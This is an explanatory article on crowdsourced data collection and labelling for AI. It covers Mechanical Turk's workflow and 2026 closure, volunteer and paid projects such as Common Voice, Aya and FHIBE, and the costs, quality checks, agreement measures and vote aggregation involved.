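# Crowdsourced data collection and labelling: cost, quality and diversity

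## What crowdsourced data work is and how it is organised

Crowdsourcing is a way of getting data or judgements from a large, open pool of people, usually online and in small tasks. An organisation that wants a million labelled photographs, or one sentence recorded in two hundred accents, splits the job into pieces that take seconds or minutes, and many people working separately do a few pieces each. The practice spread with machine learning, because most AI systems learn from examples that somebody has to make or label. Psychologists also use crowds to fill in surveys, and some investors use them to forecast company earnings.

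A contributor is anyone who supplies data or labels, paid or unpaid. An annotator is a contributor who labels, rates or ranks existing items. The requester is the person or organisation that commissions the data. A label is one annotator's judgement about one item, such as "dog", "the speaker sounds angry" or "answer B is better than answer A". If five annotators each label the same photograph once, they produce five labels, even if the finished dataset keeps only one.

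Contributors who collect data create new items, such as a recorded sentence or a filmed chore, while annotators label existing items. A requester who doubts a label can ask another person the same question, but a bad recording has to be replaced with a new one, and there is no answer key to show what it should have sounded like. Many projects involve collection followed by labelling. In ACM Queue in 2006, Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera of Amazon described a project in which one person translated a French text and another checked the translation. The two steps used different people because many people who can spot a bad translation could not have written a good one.

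### One picture, from instructions to accepted label

The same article includes a simple task, answering the question "Is there a dog in this picture?" It ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks that opened in 2005 and closed in 2026.

The requester first writes the question and the instructions. The annotator will see only the picture and what the requester has written, so the instructions have to settle awkward cases in advance, such as whether a cartoon dog or a wolf counts as a dog. The requester then decides who may take the task. Mechanical Turk let requesters demand a "qualification", which might be a test of a skill, such as reading French, or a record of success on earlier tasks.

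The requester then sets the price and the redundancy, meaning the number of labels collected for each item. In the dog example, the redundancy is five. Under Amazon's early terms, the minimum price was one US cent per answer, and the requester had to deposit the full sum in advance, plus a 10 per cent fee for Amazon. Five labels for one picture therefore cost at least 5.5 cents.

Annotators browse the listed tasks and accept the ones they want. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* for workers, a timer started when a worker accepted a task, and the task went back to the pool if time ran out. The system never gave the same person an item twice, so five labels for an item always came from five different accounts.

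Many requesters then check the work by mixing in gold questions, tasks whose answers they already know, to catch annotators who guess or misread the instructions. According to the developers' wiki Devopedia, every batch of 100 images for ImageNet, a large image collection described below, included 6 hidden gold images, and an annotator who got more than two of them wrong had to start the batch again.

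The requester then has five labels and wants one answer. Turning several labels into one label, or into a distribution of labels, is called aggregation. The simplest form is a majority vote. In the ACM Queue example, three matching answers out of five decide the label. Barr and Cabrera added that a task with no winning answer is often ambiguous. That test cannot work on their dog question, because five yes-or-no answers always include at least three that match. An ambiguous picture would show up as a 3–2 split, and a requester who keeps only the winning answer loses that information.

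Finally, the requester approves or rejects each person's work. Mechanical Turk allowed 30 days for this and released payment on approval. Amazon left the decision entirely to the requester, who also owned whatever the worker submitted.

### Marketplaces, expert networks and volunteers

Mechanical Turk was an open microtask marketplace. Almost anyone could register, requesters posted tasks at a fixed price, and neither side committed to anything beyond the current task. This arrangement suits work that any attentive adult can do and whose volume changes faster than a company can hire and dismiss staff. Amazon had this problem with its own catalogue, where, according to ACM Queue, demand could surge by millions of work units one day and switch to a different type of work the next.

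An expert network is a company that screens professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, and hires them by the hour or the project to make training data that requires their knowledge. The requester gets fewer people, knows more about each of them, and pays far more for their time.

The remaining group consists of volunteers and ordinary product users, who supply data without pay. Some do it for a cause or for fun. Others hardly notice they are doing it, such as chatbot users who press a thumbs-up button under an answer. The labels are nearly free, but the requester has little control over who provides them or which items they choose to judge.

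Requesters now ask these people for a few kinds of work. The oldest is labelling examples for supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce the labels. Marketplaces handle this well when the labels need only common sense. Preference data records which of several AI answers a person judged better. It comes from paid annotators, specialists and product users, and developers use it to train and test large language models (LLMs), the AI models that read and write text and are the basis of chatbots. A grading rubric is a checklist of what a good answer to a particular question must contain, which a person or another model can use to mark any number of answers. Writing one takes knowledge of the subject, so this work typically goes to expert networks. In evaluation, people help measure how good a finished model is by rating its output or by writing test questions that the developer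 keeps out of the training data.

### From the ESP game to expert networks

The first well-known crowd labelling system was the ESP game, which two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University put on the web in 2003. Its players were unpaid strangers who labelled pictures as a side effect of playing. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) explains how it worked. The server paired players at random, showed both the same image and gave them no way to communicate. Each typed guesses at what the other was typing, which is how the game got its name. When both had entered the same word, they scored points and moved on, trying to get through 15 images in two and a half minutes. Players were not asked to describe the image, but doing so was the easiest way to match because the image was all they knew they shared.

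Agreement between strangers thus served as the quality check, but players who want to match will type the most general word available, such as "man" or "picture". To counter this, the designers made each agreed word taboo for that image, which pushed later pairs towards more specific words. A requester could also insist that several pairs agree before a label counted, although the version then online accepted a single pair. The designers also worried that a large group could cheat by agreeing through a website to type "a" for every image. Random pairing made that hard, and if average matching times suddenly dropped, the server could pair suspected cheats with recordings of earlier honest games.

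Von Ahn and Dabbish estimated that 5,000 people playing the ESP game continuously could label every image in Google's index in 31 days. Google licensed the idea in 2006 and closed its version in September 2011 (EduTech Wiki, *ESP game*, 2013).

Amazon's Mechanical Turk instead used paid workers. It began as an internal tool. According to IEEE Spectrum, Venky Harinarayan devised a method for spreading easy but hard-to-automate work over many people in parallel, and Jeff Bezos then decided to sell it to other companies. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human chess master hidden inside, and Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". A program could send the crowd a request and get back a result, as it would with any other piece of software.

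ImageNet showed what crowdsourced labelling could do for AI research. Its makers wanted pictures for the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and worked out that a handful of employees would need 19 years to label them. According to Devopedia, they heard about Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2008. The following year, *ImageNet* (Deng et al., 2009) described 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories.

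The crowd did only part of that job, because search engines supplied the candidate pictures and the search term served as each picture's proposed label. Annotators read the definition of the category and confirmed or rejected the label. According to a summary of the paper at Simon Fraser University, several people judged each image, and an algorithm set the number of agreements required for each category. A fixed three-out-of-five rule would have collected too many judgements for easy categories or too few for hard ones.

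*Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Amazon began steering the marketplace in 2018 towards annotation for SageMaker, its machine-learning service. By then the market was starting to shift towards specialist work. As models got better at tasks that any adult can do, such as recognising a dog in a picture, they improved less with additional labels from non-experts and more with corrections from specialists. *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (The Next Web, 2026) names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that now recruit people to train models, and describes the newer firms as sellers of curated workforces and expert annotation.

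### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. On 25 August a banner on the site announced that the whole service would close, as Annie Palmer reported for CNBC that day. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Krystal Kauffman, a former full-time worker on the platform, writes that only a fraction of users saw the banner, that most workers she met heard about the closure from other workers, and that Amazon's email followed two days after the banner. The service shut on 30 September. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to review outstanding work, after which Amazon approved it automatically. SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services that could send tasks to the same crowd, lost access to it on the closing date.

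Amazon said that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close Mechanical Turk "following an assessment", which it did not publish. The closure may have been part of a wider round of closures, since a list of AWS changes compiled on 30 June by Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, gives the same 30 July date for at least eleven other Amazon features.

Outsiders were more specific. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, told CNBC that the platform had been in decline for years: Amazon invested less in it, rivals appeared, and many workers left for them. The Next Web put more weight on AI itself, arguing that the gap between what people and machines could do had closed, and cited a 2023 Swiss study in which up to 46 per cent of the platform's workers were using AI to do their tasks. (TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk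 after 21 years* gives 46 per cent as a flat finding, but it is the top of an estimated range.)

Pawloski's explanation looks like the better one. The Swiss figure suggests that models could produce answers good enough to submit, but it does not show that requesters no longer wanted people. Some clearly did. Pawloski said insurance and travel companies still relied on the service and were urgently looking for a replacement. Researchers also needed a replacement. Purdue University (2026) told staff running studies exempt from full ethics review that they could move from Mechanical Turk to Prolific without new paperwork, provided nothing else changed. However, Amazon never said how many people were active at the end. The often-repeated figure of 500,000 workers comes from its own product documentation, and nobody outside the company can tell how far the platform had shrunk.

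### Cost, quality and diversity

Any of these arrangements can be judged on what a label costs, how good it is and how much variety the data contains.

The useful measure of cost is the requester's total spending, including redundant labels, gold questions and discarded work, divided by the number of usable labels in the finished dataset. In the dog example, the advertised price was one cent, but the cost per usable label was at least 5.5 cents, excluding the cost of writing the instructions.

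Quality means accuracy when a task has a right answer. If annotators label whether pictures contain a dog, for example, the requester can count the errors against a trusted answer key. Judgements such as whether a joke is funny have no right answer, so the requester can only assess reliability, meaning whether the same item would get the same label from another annotator or on another day.

The usual evidence for reliability is inter-annotator agreement, how often annotators give the same label. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who answer at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for that:

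κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck if each kept their own overall rate of saying "dog" but ignored the pictures. Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 100 pictures:

| | Ben: dog | Ben: no dog | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana: dog | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Ana: no dog | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

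They agree on 90 pictures, so pₒ = 0.90. Each says "dog" 15 per cent of the time, so by chance they would both say "dog" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the pictures and "no dog" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Adding these gives pₑ = 0.745, so κ = 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The same 90 per cent agreement can give very different values of kappa. If half the pictures had contained dogs and Ana and Ben had agreed on 45 pictures with dogs and 45 without, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.80. If each had said "dog" just five times, never about the same picture, they would still agree on 90 pictures, but kappa would be about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

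Kappa cannot detect a mistake that both people make. If Ana and Ben both label foxes as dogs, their labels count as agreement. Kappa also assumes that two people label all the same items, which rarely happens in a crowd, so requesters often use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa, which allows different people to label different items, or Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows missing labels.

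Diversity covers the people who contribute, the content they supply or label, and the judgements they make. ImageNet's makers diversified its content by querying search engines in several languages and encouraging annotators to accept pictures even when other objects cluttered them. Diversity of people matters because people see different things in the same item. In their image-labelling game, von Ahn and Dabbish expected an average player who saw a photograph of a university lecturer to type "man" or "woman", while students at that university might type the lecturer's name. Both labels are correct, but if a student were paired with an outsider, the two might never agree on the name, and the game would keep only the vaguer word.

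## Collecting new data from many contributors

A project that collects new data has to find people who can supply what it needs, such as text in a particular language, photographs of their faces or videos of their kitchens. The organisers tell contributors what to record and how the data will be used, and ask for their consent. Contributors then record or write on their own phones and computers, where the organisers can't watch them. Other people check the submissions, and the organisers release or sell those that pass. The share of material removed varies widely. Processing shortened one set of household videos by about 6 per cent, while Sony left out almost two-thirds of the photographs it had bought for a public dataset.

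### Speech: Common Voice

Mozilla's Common Voice project collects recordings for speech recognition. It started in 2017 with English and opened to other languages a year later. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025) describes how volunteers do all the work: some submit sentences, some read them aloud and others check the recordings. The project's founding paper, *Common Voice* (2019), describes tasks that take little effort. Contributors read out a sentence shown on the screen, and can switch at any time to listening to other people's clips and voting on whether each clip matches its sentence. Mozilla releases the clips under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose.

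The first version had 1,368 hours of speech in 19 languages. Version 22 had 33,815 hours from unpaid speakers in 137 languages, including several Quechua languages of the Andes.

Validation has not always kept up with collection. In 2022 the Bengali part of Common Voice had 231,120 clips from 19,817 people, totalling 399 hours, according to *Bengali Common Voice Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022). Volunteers had validated 56 of those hours, or 14 per cent. *CoVoST* (2020), a translation dataset built on earlier Common Voice releases, used only clips that had passed validation, and reports that at least two other users had judged each one. Anyone applying that rule to the Bengali data would have to set aside at least 343 hours, most of which may be good.

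It is also hard to know how balanced the voices are, because the Bengali clips include a speaker's age, gender or accent only if that person logged in and chose to give it. A gender ratio based on these records describes only the people who answered, and the others may be quite different.

Paying people makes the checking easier to organise. *Speech-MASSIVE* (2024) recruited native speakers through Prolific at £9 an hour to read out sentences from an existing text dataset, and other participants checked the recordings. Each checker also judged four Common Voice clips as gold questions, and the researchers kept a checker's verdicts only if all four answers were right. Failed clips were recorded and checked once more, and then the process stopped whatever the outcome. The researchers wanted to avoid an endless loop, and they had noticed that checkers rejected some clips because of grammatical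 mistakes in the written sentences, which were not the speakers' fault.

### Text: Aya and OpenAssistant

Chatbots learn to follow instructions from examples of a request paired with a good answer, and most of the public examples are in English. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long attempt to write them in other languages. Anyone fluent in a language could join, and 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. They wrote new pairs, corrected existing ones (many of them machine translations) and rated each other's work. They earned points on a public leaderboard instead of money. The finished dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages.

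The team left out any correction that changed fewer than five characters and any language with fewer than 50 contributions. Registered users had covered 134 languages, but fewer than half were included in the release.

Small obstacles affected who took part. At first, contributors had to sign in through Discord, a chat service that is unavailable or little used in some countries, so the team added Google sign-in. Nearly half of the users used mobile phones. Among registered users, about 68 per cent were men, 28.5 per cent were women, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35.

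Language coverage depended more on the volunteers' enthusiasm than on the team's plan. The original list of 101 languages included 42 European and 14 African ones, but African languages received 27.4 per cent of contributions, about twice the combined share of languages from Europe, Latin America and all other regions outside Asia. Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, had the most pairs, with 14,597, while Kurdish had 79. Wolof was not on the original list and was added because enough of its speakers volunteered.

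Participation was just as lopsided within languages. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, the five most active people supplied all the data, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did, so Aya's Zulu data reflects a single person's vocabulary, interests and mistakes. One contributor misunderstood the format and made 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic that used the first part of a passage as the request and the rest as the answer.

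OpenAssistant, an effort to build an open chatbot, attracted more people. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that over 13,500 volunteers around the world produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, writing both the user's and the chatbot's side of the conversation. The volunteers also gave 461,292 quality ratings, nearly three per message. The project produced just over 10,000 complete conversation trees, in which one opening message branches into alternative replies.

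OpenAssistant had more than four times as many volunteers as Aya but covered about half as many languages. Having more volunteers does not by itself fill the gaps in a dataset evenly. Aya covered more languages because it recruited and organised people by language, but in some places it still depended on one or two enthusiasts.

### Photographs of people: FHIBE

Researchers have usually collected photographs of people from the web without asking them. Sony AI instead built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) from 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories, all of whom consented and received payment (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). The dataset is used to test whether vision systems work equally well for different people.

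Sony used outside vendors to recruit participants. It considered ten, tried out six and chose four, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). The vendors had to tell candidates the pay range, the purpose and the risks, including that someone could misuse their published picture to make a deepfake. Participants had to be adults, sign a consent form and pass a short English test. Each could send up to ten photographs, including old ones, as long as they were unedited and came from a digital device released in 2011 or later. Participants can still withdraw and keep the money. When someone does, Sony issues a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one.

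Three vendors delivered 28,703 images, which shrank as follows:

| Stage | Images |
| --- | --- |
| Delivered by vendors | 28,703 |
| Poor quality or outside the specifications | −6,868 |
| Faulty consent or copyright forms | −5,855 |
| Suspected of showing someone other than the sender | −3,848 |
| Everything else | −1,814 |
| Released | 10,318 |

The "everything else" row is simply the remainder. It includes images that Sony dropped at random because their demographic group already had enough.

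The delivered images cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 per delivered image and about $30 per released image. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform added around $450,000, raising the total to about $74 per released image, excluding the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. Images without people can be far cheaper. Xiang and colleagues cite a cost of $1.08 per image for GeoDE, a collection of 61,940 images.

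Median pay for the people in the photographs was 12 times the applicable minimum wage, but such generous pay seems to have attracted cheats. Vendors struggled to get pictures of some groups, such as older people, and offered more for them, which gave people a reason to send in photographs of strangers. Sony's checkers searched for copies on the web and looked for contradictions, such as a landmark that did not fit the stated location. The images they removed as suspicious disproportionately showed older people, people with lighter skin, and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Xiang and colleagues speculate that the minimum-wage rule may also have led some people to claim they lived in richer countries.

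Some doubtful pictures almost certainly remain. After these removals, the team checked a random sample of 400 remaining subjects by hand, found 14 of them online and deleted those 14. At the same rate, about 50 more of the people it did not sample would also be online.

Sony had specified roughly equal numbers across 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but it missed that target. African and Asian ancestries and younger people are over-represented, while older people are under-represented despite being offered higher rates. Africa supplies 44.7 per cent of FHIBE's images, compared with about 3 per cent in COCO and FACET, two widely used datasets built from web images. The extra money meant to reach missing groups brought in impostors as well as genuine participants, and telling them apart cost more money.

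### First-person video: training robots

A robot learning to load a dishwasher needs video of hands loading dishwashers, preferably filmed from where the robot's camera would be. The web has little footage of this kind, so several companies now pay people to film themselves.

KEYT, a local television station, reports that the Californian start-up Micro1 has about 4,000 contractors in 71 countries, who send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Each contractor gets a head mount for a camera and a list of tasks such as cooking, gardening and pet care, and must submit at least ten hours of video a week. Pay is around $15 an hour, according to Humanoid Guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

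Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, runs an app called Index that anyone can download. Figure's *Introducing Index*, published in August 2026, reported 264,000 downloads in 108 countries, 16 million uploaded videos and $15 million in payments to contributors, or about 94 cents per video. By October, the company's founder was reporting 1.26 million downloads and 37.5 million videos, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The number of countries had risen only to 112, because once an app is available nearly everywhere, extra users add homes and habits but few new countries.

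Contributors usually earn money only for footage that passes inspection. 易 tried the Chinese platform Mifengpai by filming about half an hour of wiping tables and similar chores. The platform accepted just over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan, a little over a dollar. Its basic rate was 20 yuan per accepted hour, with bonuses of up to 25 yuan more for people who filmed a lot in a day. The camera cost at least 19 yuan a day to rent, so someone on the basic rate would spend almost all their pay for the day's first accepted hour on rent.

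Platforms can reject a recording for a narrow reason. *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money* describes a five-minute dishwashing video that a platform called Luel rejected because the hands were not visible in enough frames. A few days later Luel reversed its decision, noting that the hands appeared in 83 per cent of the frames it had sampled, and paid 55 cents. Another platform in the same account, Waffle Video, offered $25 per hour of video.

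Few of these companies publish rejection rates, but the AI developer Reka provides partial data. RekaDaily-10k, its open dataset of household video filmed by paid collectors, has 10,865 hours of raw footage and 10,200 hours after processing. This 6 per cent loss is far smaller than that of Sony's FHIBE, but the two are hard to compare. Reka asked for unscripted daily life and applied only basic checks to the raw version, whereas Sony required a signed form for every person and a clear view of each head.

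The footage seems to help robots. 易 describes a test of 72 tasks in which Nvidia increased the first-person human video used to train its GR00T 2 model from none to over 400,000 hours. The average share of each task that the robot completed rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The model also trained on other data, including demonstrations by people steering robots remotely. Human video cannot entirely replace this other data, because a camera on a seamstress's head records where her fingers go but not how hard they press.

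### How varied data can still be narrow

People given the same instructions tend to carry them out in the same few ways. The best-known example comes from SNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell what follows from a sentence. Mechanical Turk workers read a photo caption and wrote three new sentences: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each new sentence's type without seeing the caption. It should have done no better than guessing, which would be right about a third of the time, but it was right about 67 per cent of the time.

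It had detected the workers' shortcuts. Workers could easily write a false sentence by adding "nobody" or saying that the people were asleep, and a true one by making the caption vaguer, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". Players of the ESP game had also tended to use general words.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant traced such habits to individuals in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019). In the language datasets they studied, a small number of workers had written most of the examples. Models did better when the input identified the worker who wrote each example, and they often did worse on examples by workers absent from the training data. Researchers usually split a dataset into training and test sets at random, so the same workers appear in both and the problem is hidden. Geva et al. proposed reserving some workers' examples for the test set.

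Later research traced part of the problem to requesters. Parmar and colleagues, in *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2023), examined 14 language benchmarks and found that workers copied patterns from the examples in their instructions. Models learned those patterns and performed worse on items without them, so their benchmark scores were too high.

Scoring rules can have a similar effect. Halfway through the Aya project, the team introduced a quality score based on other contributors' ratings, along with guidance to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers soon became markedly longer, as the team wanted, but this also means the leaderboard influenced how thousands of people from dozens of countries wrote.

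Common Voice has a different limitation, which is that many of its Bengali speakers read sentences taken at random from Wikipedia. Their voices and microphones differ, but the recordings contain little of the hesitation and slang of ordinary conversation, and adding more readers would not change that.

A photo dataset can also include varied people without having equally varied images. Xiang and colleagues compared datasets by their Vendi score, which can be read as the number of completely different images that would be as varied as the whole set. FHIBE scored 69.6, compared with 28.7 and 41.9 for two earlier datasets collected with consent. Three web-scraped datasets scored between 86 and 151, although FHIBE covers people from Africa far better than any of them. FHIBE's subjects tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, probably in part because Sony required a visible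 head in every picture and an entire body in at least 70 per cent. The subjects came from 81 countries, but the choice of people was still limited because the project materials were all in English and residents of mainland China and four US states could not take part.

The problem is especially easy to see in robot video, where hours of footage are a poor measure of variety. Zhongyu Li, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Huxiu that repeating one clip 100,000 times could produce 100,000 hours of footage with hardly any more useful information. 易 also describes a clothing factory where nearly all the workers wear cameras for an extra 10 yuan an hour. They can film a huge amount of sewing, but most of it will look alike.

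*In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that customers of Memories.ai, another company that pays people to film, increasingly ask for more workplaces, tasks and camera angles. Videos of two people making coffee in different kitchens can both be useful to them. Figure compares each new clip with those it has already accepted, discards near-copies and sets quotas for tasks. It reports 373 tasks and 116 environments per 1,000 hours, or almost nine hours per environment. These figures are more informative than total hours, and other sellers would do well to publish them.

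### Volunteers or paid contributors

The average amount that each person supplies differs greatly between projects:

| Project | Reward | Contributors | Average per contributor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Voice, Bengali | None | 19,817 | 72 seconds of speech |
| OpenAssistant | None | Over 13,500 | 12 messages |
| Aya | Leaderboard points | 2,997 | 68 text pairs |
| FHIBE | At least the local minimum wage | 1,711 senders | 6 released photographs |
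| Micro1 | About $15 an hour | About 4,000 | 40 hours of video a month |

Even these averages overstate what the typical volunteer contributes, because a few prolific people raise them. Aya's contributors were very active just after joining, then did less, and worked on five days on average. Micro1 can require ten hours a week because it pays. Figure's app also pays but has no such requirement, and many people stop using it. In August it had 44,000 weekly active users, one for every six downloads.

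Paid collection is also much faster. Common Voice took about eight years to reach 33,815 hours, while Micro1 receives nearly five times that much every month. Shao reports that Memories.ai's network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of its platform's trial. The comparison is a little unfair to Common Voice because people can film chores they would have done anyway, whereas an hour of Bengali speech contains about 580 separately recorded sentences.

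Using volunteers saves a limited amount of money, because payments to contributors are often the smaller part of a project's cost. FHIBE's fixed costs exceeded what Sony paid for the photographs. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* said an hour of robot video costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. A volunteer project saves only the capture cost.

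Volunteers are hardest to replace when a project needs broad coverage, because they will work on languages in which no company wants to buy data, as Aya's Malagasy and Wolof speakers did. But a project cannot recruit volunteers on demand, and Aya's organisers could not fill the gaps in some languages despite persistent recruiting. A requester who pays can set quotas, but payment draws people mainly from places where the rate is attractive and workers have the right equipment. Lower-middle-income countries account for 71.5 per cent of FHIBE's images, and low-income countries for 0.3 per cent.

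A project can combine volunteer and paid work by paying people to do what volunteers neglect. For example, Common Voice has 343 hours of unvalidated Bengali speech, which would take 686 hours to play to two listeners each. At the £9 an hour that Speech-MASSIVE paid, this would cost about £6,200, or perhaps two or three times as much with time for reading and clicking. The amount of checked speech would rise about sevenfold, from 56 hours to 399.

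## Screening workers and combining their labels

Requesters on an open marketplace know little about the people who accept their tasks, so they guard against bad labels by testing workers before or while they work and by asking several workers the same question. Most large projects do both. Neither helps much if workers can't understand the task. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) cites studies linking clearer task descriptions to better work.

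### Tests before and during the work

Requesters use a qualification test before the job to decide who may take it. A training round, also held before the job, teaches people by giving them a few practice tasks and showing them what they got wrong. Gold questions usually come up during the job, so they can catch someone who passes the qualification test and then stops trying. Some requesters also use the scores to award bonuses.

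An attention check is a cruder test, such as a sentence in the middle of a long survey question telling the reader to tick the third box. Anyone who is reading will pass, so it can catch people who click at random, but it cannot show whether a worker can tell a husky from a wolf. Requesters also look at speed to catch careless workers, since nobody can judge a picture properly in half a second.

*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites evidence that the examples chosen for training can bias workers' later answers. Similarly, Parmar and colleagues found that workers copied from examples when writing new text.

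### Where to set the pass mark

Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no gold questions and the pass mark is eight. Someone who guesses is equally likely to produce any of 1,024 answer sheets. Of these, 56 pass (45 with eight right answers, 10 with nine and 1 with ten), so a guesser passes 5.5 per cent of the time. A competent worker who is right 85 per cent of the time fails the test about 18 per cent of the time.

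Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other:

| Pass mark | Guesser passes | 85% accurate worker fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 out of 10 | 17.2% | 5.0% |
| 8 out of 10 | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| 9 out of 10 | 1.1% | 45.6% |
| 15 out of 20 | 2.1% | 6.7% |

The last row is better than the 8-out-of-10 test in both columns. A longer test separates the two groups more accurately but takes more of everyone's time.

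How much this matters depends on who applies. If 300 of 1,000 applicants are guessing and the other 700 are 85 per cent accurate, the 8-out-of-10 test admits about 16 guessers and 574 competent workers. Guessers make up 30 per cent of the applicants but under 3 per cent of those admitted. The test also turns away 126 competent people, which may not matter to a requester with plenty of applicants but is a serious problem for one who needs workers who are hard to find, such as Zulu speakers.

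### Two recent examples

Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, studied image generators that muddle words with several meanings. Asked for a "crane", a model may draw the bird, the machine or some mixture of the two. Crowdworkers looked at each picture and ticked every meaning they could see in it. To get that job they had to pass a training round and an exam:

| Stage | People |
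| --- | --- |
| Started training | 7,765 |
| Got at least 3 of 5 practice tasks right | 6,477 |
| Finished the 21-task exam | 5,297 |
| Got at least 18 exam tasks right | 1,138 |

Training removed about a sixth of the people and the exam removed most of the rest, leaving 15 per cent of those who started. The team described the pass mark of 18 out of 21 as an 85 per cent threshold, but someone who is 85 per cent accurate would fail about 39 per cent of the time by chance, and someone who is 90 per cent accurate would fail 15 per cent of the time. A requester who wants to keep most people at a given level of accuracy has to set the pass mark below that level.

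Each task given to the successful candidates had a 10 per cent chance of being a hidden gold question. Kaskov and colleagues paid people who got one wrong but blocked them from further work, removing 455 annotators in total. They also suspended anyone who answered in under a second and capped everyone at 200 tasks a day.

If one mistake was enough for removal, the rule was unfair to careful people who did a lot of work. Someone who answers 99 per cent of gold questions correctly and sees 20 in a full day has an 18 per cent chance of removal that day and a 63 per cent chance within five such days. A rule based on a person's recent error rate would be fairer and would remove fewer good annotators.

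The same figures suggest that the gold questions were much easier than the real work. Annotators answered 57,822 of them, so if each of the 455 removals followed a single mistake, they got more than 99 per cent right. Yet they never reached the required agreement on 9 per cent of the ordinary pictures. The team had chosen gold questions with unambiguous answers, as most requesters do, because it is unfair to punish someone over a debatable picture. A perfect gold score therefore shows little about how a person handles the difficult pictures. Researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) similarly said that gold labels that don't represent the concept being labelled will systematically miss problems.

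*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) screened annotators for close agreement with experts. The dataset has 1,648 videos of protests, car crashes, arson and ship collisions, along with similar scenes in which nothing goes wrong. Annotators judged whether each video was risky and marked when the danger first became visible.

Three researchers first labelled 60 videos and argued about the differences, such as whether a car drifting slightly out of its lane counted as a warning or only a car about to hit another. They settled on the earliest point at which a reasonable observer would see a raised chance of an accident. They also banned guesses about motives, so they replaced "the person intends to attack" with a description of someone holding an object and moving quickly towards another person. After these revisions, the researchers reached 96 per cent consensus.

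Mechanical Turk workers then took a 50-video test. To stay, they had to agree with the experts on more than 98 per cent of the category labels and more than 90 per cent of the timestamps and descriptions. Seven people made the final team. If each video had one category label, 49 matches out of 50 would be exactly 98 per cent, so workers had to match all 50. A worker who was 98 per cent accurate would pass that part only 36 per cent of the time.

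This is probably reasonable for a job that requires accuracy to a fraction of a second. But it selects people who see danger where three particular researchers see it, and seven annotators can provide only a little of the variety that is one reason to use a crowd.

### Counting votes

Screening leaves a pool of people who still make mistakes, so requesters collect several labels and combine them. Suppose that n people answer a yes-or-no question, with n an odd number, and that each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

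P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k people are right. For three people who are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The sum is 0.784.

| Accuracy of each person | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
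| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

Voting amplifies the crowd's existing tendency, so if people are right less than half the time, as they may be on a trick question, adding votes makes the result worse. Screening workers helps even when their votes are combined. In the table, three people who are each 90 per cent accurate do better than nine who are each 70 per cent accurate.

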